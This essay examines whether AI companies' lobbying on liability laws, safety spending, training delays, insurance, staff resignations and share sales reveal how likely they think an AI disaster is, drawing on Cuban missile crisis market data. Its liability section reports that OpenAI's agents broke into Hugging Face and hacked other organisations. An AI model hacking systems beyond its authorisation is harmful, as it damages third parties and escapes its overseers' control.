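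KTVU reported that Anthropic decided in late November to delay training its latest model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Its shares rose strongly between November 23 and December 3, but the rally followed Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether shareholders expected the delay to reduce sales or prevent a disaster.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. It finds that companies' disclosures seem to catch up with incidents only where someone can hold the company to account for the harm. It leaves the link from incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns for future research. If its finding is right, that research will probably show that share prices react to harms that companies have to pay for, but not to many others.

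Share prices react when AI threatens some companies more than others. In early 2026, software companies' shares fell to a third below their peak because investors feared AI would replace their products, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. The S&P 500 was close to a record high at the time.

Nuclear accidents are an older example. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) reviews studies of how they affected electricity companies' share prices. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, shares in companies with nuclear plants fell far more than shares in those without. After Chernobyl in 1986, most utilities' shares barely moved, but those of companies with large unapproved nuclear projects fell more, presumably because investors expected stricter regulation. An AI accident might similarly do the most damage to developers that still need a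 government's permission.

### Shares in the Cuban missile crisis

The best evidence on how shares respond to a threat of annihilation comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The Market Monetarist's blog post *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) points out that the S&P 500 "flatlined" over the 13 days of the crisis, and suggests that the world may not have been so close to war.

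The two-week figure doesn't show that share prices fell sharply and then recovered. President Kennedy revealed the missiles in a television address on the evening of October 22. Time reported that the Dow Jones index had its biggest drop in four months the next day, and that speculators rushed to buy gold, sugar and copper. Burdekin and Siklos confirm that prices broke significantly from their earlier pattern that day, though the fall was smaller than some others that year. They also find that uncertainty made the very worst days worse in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

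Even so, they doubt that share prices can properly reflect something as final as nuclear annihilation. They cite France and Poland in 1940, where share indices had fallen less than 25% from their peaks even though both countries were about to disappear as independent states.

Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, looked for fear of war in particular by comparing companies based in the ten most populous urban areas, which officials and the public thought likelier targets, with companies based elsewhere. American shares fell 2.63% on the day after Kennedy's speech, and the big-city companies did 0.73 percentage points worse than the others. That gap shrank as the crisis eased. Randomly assigning companies to cities rarely produced a gap as large, so investors seem to have priced the risk of destruction.

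This comparison works because investors expected some companies to survive a war. If they had expected it to kill everyone, they would have had no reason to prefer a factory in Nebraska to one in New York. In a 1963 survey, most Americans thought the country could recover from a war, although another poll found that most put their own chance of surviving at 50% or less.

Finer then asked whether the overall fall was large enough. From opinion polls and the record of earlier nuclear standoffs, he estimated that such a crisis had a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. If a war would have halved share values, that chance would justify a 4.5% fall even among investors who didn't care about risk, though prices may already have included some of the danger. The market's reaction fits his full model only if risk aversion was about 2, assuming a war would halve survivors' spending, or about 1.4, assuming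 it would cut their spending by 90%. Economists usually need values of 3 or more to explain share prices.

He offers three explanations for the mismatch. Investors may have underreacted, they may have minded risk less than economists assume, or the polls may be a poor guide to what shareholders believed. If investors did underreact, which the data can't rule out, then share prices understate the risk of even those disasters that investors expect to survive.

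## Does lobbying over liability reveal what AI companies expect?

An AI company's executives see the results of failed safety tests, so they can judge better than shareholders how dangerous its AI is. They seldom publish a frank estimate of the chance of disaster, but they make expensive decisions that depend on one. Economists call a belief inferred from such decisions, instead of from statements, a revealed preference. Some critics of AI companies think the companies' lobbying over liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is a good place to look for such beliefs.

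If a legislature proposes making developers pay for any disaster their AI causes, a company that is sure its AI will never cause one gives up almost nothing by agreeing. The executives of a company that spends millions of dollars to stop the law presumably see some chance of having to pay.

### The argument as an inequality

Let p be the chance that the company's AI causes a disaster while the law is in force, L the damage, and W what the company is worth. The company can't pay more than it has, so it can lose at most min(L, W), the smaller of the two. The law makes it pay an extra share, s, of the damage, on top of what courts would already make it pay. The law also costs c in paperwork and groundless lawsuits. It may bring benefits too, such as reassuring customers or heading off a harsher law. A company that doesn't care about risk resists when

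p × min(L, W) × s + c > benefit

The extra share can be much less than 100%, because courts in the United States can already make a careless company pay. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this with the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay if the tiger hurts someone, however strong the cage was. Moving to strict liability therefore adds liability only for disasters that happen despite reasonable care, or in which victims can't prove carelessness.

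Suppose a company spends $10 million on lobbying and expects this to cut the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points. The spending is worthwhile only if the law would cost the company at least $100 million. If the company is worth $500 billion, the law would make it pay for everything, and there are no other costs or benefits, then p is at least 0.02%. But if paperwork and groundless suits would cost $100 million, those costs alone would justify the spending, and p could be zero.

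The answer also depends on how much the company expects its lobbyists to achieve.

| Cut in the law's chance of passing | Least the law must cost the company | Minimum p if c is zero | Minimum p if c is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | $20 million | 0.004% | 0 |
| 10 points | $100 million | 0.02% | 0 |
| 1 point | $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.18% |

Real political spending is even harder to interpret. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that promotes AI, according to Gizmodo. With a ten-point effect and the same $500 billion at stake, that would imply a p of at least 0.05%. But the couple gave their own money, and the fund's backers want to block strict AI rules in general, not just liability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that he doesn't think such spending works, in an interview published in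 Russian as ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026).

### California's bill and its successors

The first big fight over liability for AI disasters was about California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and report incidents. Their liability for harm would have depended partly on how good the protocols were.

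The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* quotes the letter about California's AI bill that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom. Kwon wanted federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws" and warned that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic wrote in its own letter that serious misuse of AI could come within one to three years. It objected that the bill was too prescriptive in places and gave regulators too much power, but judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill.

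Taken literally, the argument from lobbying would mean that OpenAI expected a disaster and Anthropic didn't, although only Anthropic warned of one in its letter. Anthropic could fear a disaster and still accept the bill if it thought its own protocols would keep its liability small. It may also have expected a law that punishes careless developers to help a company that markets itself as careful.

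OpenAI may have opposed SB 1047 as much for its audits as for its liability provisions. Later bills help a little to separate the two motives. In 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, rewrote a different bill, SB 53, to require published safety protocols and transparency reports. He announced the changes with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. New York's RAISE Act also left out SB 1047's liability provisions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Both bills became law.

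An OpenAI spokesperson later cited the company's work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for breaking them. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, which included liability, but by its own account it helped with laws that left liability out. All of these measures required safety protocols and incident reports, so the difference in OpenAI's response is some of the better evidence that liability itself mattered to the company. It doesn't show why, since a company might fear a flood of groundless suits without expecting a disaster. The difference may also have other explanations, because SB 1047 also required outside audits and OpenAI had other reasons to look cooperative by 2025.

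A company's position on the RAISE Act alone provides no evidence about p. The Act adds no liability, so s is zero, and the company's position depends only on whether the paperwork costs more than the law is worth to it.

### A shield in Illinois

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, which would reduce liability. OpenAI backed the bill in April. PPC Land calls this a notable shift because OpenAI had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

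Under the terms described in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, a developer that published a safety plan would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did over $1 billion of property damage, unless it caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly". This protection would apply even if its AI had helped someone build a nuclear or biological weapon.

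OpenAI said Illinois bill SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable when their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Law professor Anat Lior of Drexel University objected that the law usually ignores a defendant's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous, and Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible".

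This is a cleaner test than SB 1047 because SB 3444 would mainly affect liability. The shield's value to a developer depends on how many disasters would come from carelessness that falls short of recklessness. Suppose half of them would, and that the developer is worth $500 billion. If it sees a 0.1% chance of a disaster large enough to ruin it, the shield is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $250 million. The shield is worth the same amount to a developer that sees no chance of ruin but a 50% chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. We can't tell from OpenAI's support for the bill which of these it has in mind.

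Here p also includes the chance of misuse. A company could want protection from liability because it expects a terrorist to misuse its model eventually, even if it is confident the model will never act dangerously on its own.

OpenAI also may have risked little by supporting the bill. It issued statements in favor of the bill, which experts told Fortune was unlikely to pass. The statements brought bad publicity, but probably not enough to imply that OpenAI had a large stake in the bill.

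### After the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, senators from both parties called on September 30 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI (Grande (2026), *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

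Altman's position seems to have changed too. In the Politico interview he called for a new system of liability for companies whose models carry out cyberattacks on their own, and said OpenAI would bear some form of responsibility if something went wrong during training. Six months earlier, OpenAI had backed the Illinois shield. Its resistance to liability softened after its agents had started hacking other organisations, but should have grown if fear of having to pay drove its lobbying. It probably softened because rejecting all liability after the break-ins would have invited a harsher law.

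The SAFE AI Act may be a better test. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19 that includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The newsletter Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, so companies don't yet have a final liability clause to lobby over.

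Even a fierce fight over that clause would reveal little about how likely companies think a catastrophe is. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI revealed within two months, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. With hacks that frequent, everybody knows that p is high for this kind of harm, so companies would be fighting about how large the bills might be.

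In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. The draft would also override some state laws, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied to critics that the bill "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies remain liable under existing law even when they follow the new safety rules, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

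Keeping existing law leaves s at zero, so Anthropic isn't offering to pay for anything that a court couldn't already make it pay for. But it is forgoing a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they comply with regulations. OpenAI would have received one in Illinois for little more than publishing a plan. Forgoing this protection is modest evidence that Anthropic isn't very afraid of being sued.

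General statements in favor of liability are even weaker evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a blueprint for AI law that promises liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The institute points out that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves turning it into a usable standard for later. Endorsing such a principle commits a company to nothing until somebody decides who has to prove what.

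### Other reasons to resist

A company that puts the chance of disaster at zero might still oppose liability because of the precedent. If it accepts that it must pay for disasters even when it wasn't careless, legislators may apply the same rule to defamation, bad medical advice and suicides. Suppose that conceding the point on disasters adds five percentage points to the chance of a general rule that would cost the company $4 billion. The concession then has an expected cost of $200 million from the precedent alone. OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork is similar, since a developer may accept one federal rule but not fifty different state rules.

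Managers may also dislike large losses more than the inequality allows for. If they would pay $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $30 million, an analyst who ignores this aversion will infer a p more than three times too high. Credit default swap spreads overstate the chance of default for much the same reason.

A company may also support regulation because it would hold back rivals. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts the accusation by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, that Anthropic is engaged in regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that suit itself and keep competitors out. Safety rules can have this effect. Testing and paperwork that cost $20 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with annual sales of $40 billion, but 40% of the revenue of one with sales of $50 million.

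Liability, by contrast, burdens large companies more than small ones, because a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion. A large company that wanted to burden small rivals would therefore ask for tests and audits but not for more liability, which is roughly what Amodei has proposed. A company that sincerely feared extinction would do the same, since a lawsuit can't help anyone afterward, so his proposals are weak evidence of his motives.

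All these explanations would make p look higher than it is, but free riding makes it look lower. If an industry fund is already fighting a bill, a company that fears the bill can save its money, so low spending doesn't show that a company feels safe.

### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court might order it to pay. Every AI company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster, so the inequality uses min(L, W) instead of L. The table shows what a $100 million stake would imply about the chance of disasters of different sizes, for a company worth $500 billion that would have to pay for all damage up to that amount and faces no other costs.

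| Damage | Most the company could pay | Chance implied by a $100 million stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | 0.02% |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | 0.02% |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Any chance at all |

A company might therefore spend the same amount on lobbying whether it expects a fairly ordinary accident or sees a tiny chance of ruin. The amount it could lose to liability stops growing once the damage exceeds $500 billion, and extinction adds nothing to that amount, because no court would be left to award damages.

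A small developer not lobbying isn't reassuring either. A developer worth only $1 billion, with a model just as dangerous as the large company's, would have at most a five-hundredth as much to lose and might not lobby at all.

Criminal liability, which the senators also want, is less affected by this limit, because an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money left. Strong resistance to it would be better evidence about whether companies expect very large disasters, though some executives would resist only because they feared wrongful prosecution.

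### Choices that would be more telling

Lobbying is hard to interpret because a law changes many things at once. It would be easier to learn from a choice in which only the liability for disasters varied. Suppose a law let each developer choose every year between full liability and a fee that caps its liability at $10 billion. The paperwork and the groundless suits would be about the same either way, so c would mostly drop out. For a disaster that would ruin a company worth $500 billion, the cap saves $490 billion. A developer that doesn't care about risk would pay for the cap if

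p × $490 billion > fee

A developer that accepted the cap at $50 million a year but refused it at $200 million would show that it puts p between about 0.01% and 0.04% a year. This estimate would be too high for companies that are averse to risk. A company might also refuse the cap to look confident, since $50 million is a reasonable amount to spend on advertising that its AI is safe. The US system for nuclear accidents also caps liability, but it provides no similar evidence because operators can't choose whether to accept the cap.

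Insurance purchases by the largest AI companies would be evidence of what they expect. A developer worth over $1 trillion can absorb a loss of $1 billion, so it has little need to insure against one. If it paid $30 million a year for $1 billion of cover, its executives would probably think the annual chance of a claim was not far below 3%. Not buying insurance is harder to interpret, because insurers exclude or limit so much of this risk.

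Developers could also offer indemnities, which are promises to pay their customers' losses. Suppose each customer paid an extra $5,000 a year for a promise to cover losses of up to $10 million. The developer would expect to make money if each customer had less than a 0.05% chance of a full loss each year. Developers could do this without legislation, so one that refused couldn't blame a patchwork of state laws. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, says that developers instead use their contracts to push liability onto smaller companies.

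That practice is weak evidence that developers expect trouble. They may have more bargaining power than their customers, or worry that a guarantee would lead customers to use AI carelessly. A single fault could also hit all 10,000 customers at once and cost $100 billion. If a developer still offered the guarantee at a low price, covering harm caused by the model rather than the customer, that would be much better evidence of confidence than a press release.

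### Safety spending and delays

Anthropic said in September that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times. Critics could take this low figure as a sign that the company doesn't believe its own warnings.

But safety spending depends on how much good the next dollar would do, and only indirectly on how large the risk is. A company that saw a 50% chance of disaster and thought nothing could reduce it would spend nothing on safety. Suppose Anthropic's research computing costs $10 billion a year, so that 6% is $600 million. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, spending that much pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of ruin by 0.034 percentage points, so even a company that puts its total risk at 0.1% could reasonably do it. Safety work also makes models more reliable, which customers pay for.

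On the other hand, a 10% chance of ruin would mean an expected loss of $175 billion, about 300 times the assumed spending. A company that believed in that risk and spent so little might think that more computing power wouldn't help much, or that a rival would cause the disaster anyway, or it might care mainly about losses its shareholders would feel. One week's figure for one kind of spending can't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out the salaries of safety staff.

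Delays may be better evidence, because they hold up the work that earns a company its money. InfoCom reports that Anthropic is delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the reason. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

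Anthropic's market value is roughly 40 times its yearly sales, and six weeks of sales come to about $5 billion. Even if the six-week delay cost that much, shareholders would gain overall if it cut the chance of total loss by 0.3 percentage points. The true cost is surely lower, because customers would keep paying for the existing models.

Amodei's plans also show how much competition limits what a company will do alone. He suggests a law making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. A company loses less ground by waiting when its rivals have to wait too. So companies probably restrain themselves less than their executives think the risk deserves. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts think even his proposed law wouldn't stop the most dangerous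 advances.

Other conduct by AI companies has more than one explanation. Altman cited safety when he said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, but chip shares had fallen 29% between June 22 and July 29, which is also a good reason to wait. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown. In its draft prospectus, the company told investors that its revenue depends on frequent releases.

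### Resignations and share sales

Employees know more than the public and have less reason than executives to protect the company. A researcher who resigns over safety gives up a high salary and perhaps some shares, so her departure seems more credible than a warning from a current employee.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger publicly supported him but stayed. The same week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios. Christiano says he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment methods improve. All three are deeply worried, so their choices probably depended more on where each thought he could do some good than on how likely each thought a disaster was.

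Resignation rates would be more useful than single cases. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers, and its other technical staff leave at a rate of 10% a year. At that rate, about five safety researchers would leave each year, and ten or more would leave by chance only about once in 40 years. Even if ten did leave, they might have gone for better offers, since rivals want to hire them.

Staff decisions to sell or keep shares look like even better evidence, because they involve large sums and no publicity. Now that Anthropic is listed, US rules require its directors and senior officers to report their trades, usually within two business days. Ordinary researchers don't have to, so the public won't see what the safety team does with its shares.

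Even complete records would be hard to interpret. A researcher with $20 million in Anthropic shares and little else should sell many of them to diversify, however safe she thinks the company is. If she expects extinction, she has a reason to sell some shares and spend the money soon, but not to swap them for bonds. If she expects lawsuits to ruin Anthropic but leave the rest of the world intact, she should sell the shares and buy something else. So heavy selling might mean that staff fear a limited disaster, but staff who keep their shares could still expect extinction. The most informative comparison would be between safety researchers and, say, salespeople with similar holdings.

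### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies warn of catastrophe as a sales tactic. Axios notes that many people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's flotation, while others saw it as a public-relations disaster. Sacks accuses Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest labs could use their calls for caution to look like the safest choice for investors, and so build a "moat" against smaller rivals. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, says the companies are writing their own auditing standards instead of asking the agency for more oversight.

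If a company would issue warnings whether or not it believed them, the warnings are poor evidence of what it expects. Suppose a company that expects a disaster would warn the public 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 60% of the time to get attention. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a company expected a disaster should raise that only to about 27% after hearing a warning.

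The argument from lobbying was supposed to avoid this problem, but it leads to an odd conclusion. A company that only pretended to fear a disaster could accept liability for one at little expected cost. Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois shield would then suggest that its warnings are marketing, while OpenAI's support would suggest that its fears are real. Hardly anyone on either side of the debate interprets the companies' conduct that way, and most people seem to treat support for liability as a sign of good faith.

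The history of these warnings counts against the marketing explanation. Axios points out that leading AI researchers have given similar odds for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and he has no AI company to promote. The warnings can also cost the industry money. Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $600 billion in market value in the two trading days after Amodei's September essay, as investors worried that slower development would mean fewer chip sales. Shares recovered partly because Amodei and Altman then stressed that their companies wouldn't invest less, which made the call for a slowdown less costly and so less informative.

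Lobbying can't settle the question of sincerity either, because it implies only a small minimum probability. In the example, spending $10 million on lobbyists implied a p of at least 0.02%, while Hubinger's estimate for extinction is over 10%, more than 500 times higher. A company could have spent the $10 million whether its executives privately believed the probability was 0.02% or 10%.

Executives' private remarks might be more useful evidence. Kahn cites an Axios report that officials at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately rehearsed how to handle the backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Axios named no sources, and rehearsals are weak evidence that a company expects a disaster, since hospitals also practise for plane crashes that they don't expect. But Axios also reported that top executives and researchers believe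 a major incident is "inevitable", which is a much stronger claim than anyone could infer from their lobbying. The details of liability law would matter most to the companies in this kind of disaster, because courts would still be open and victims could sue.
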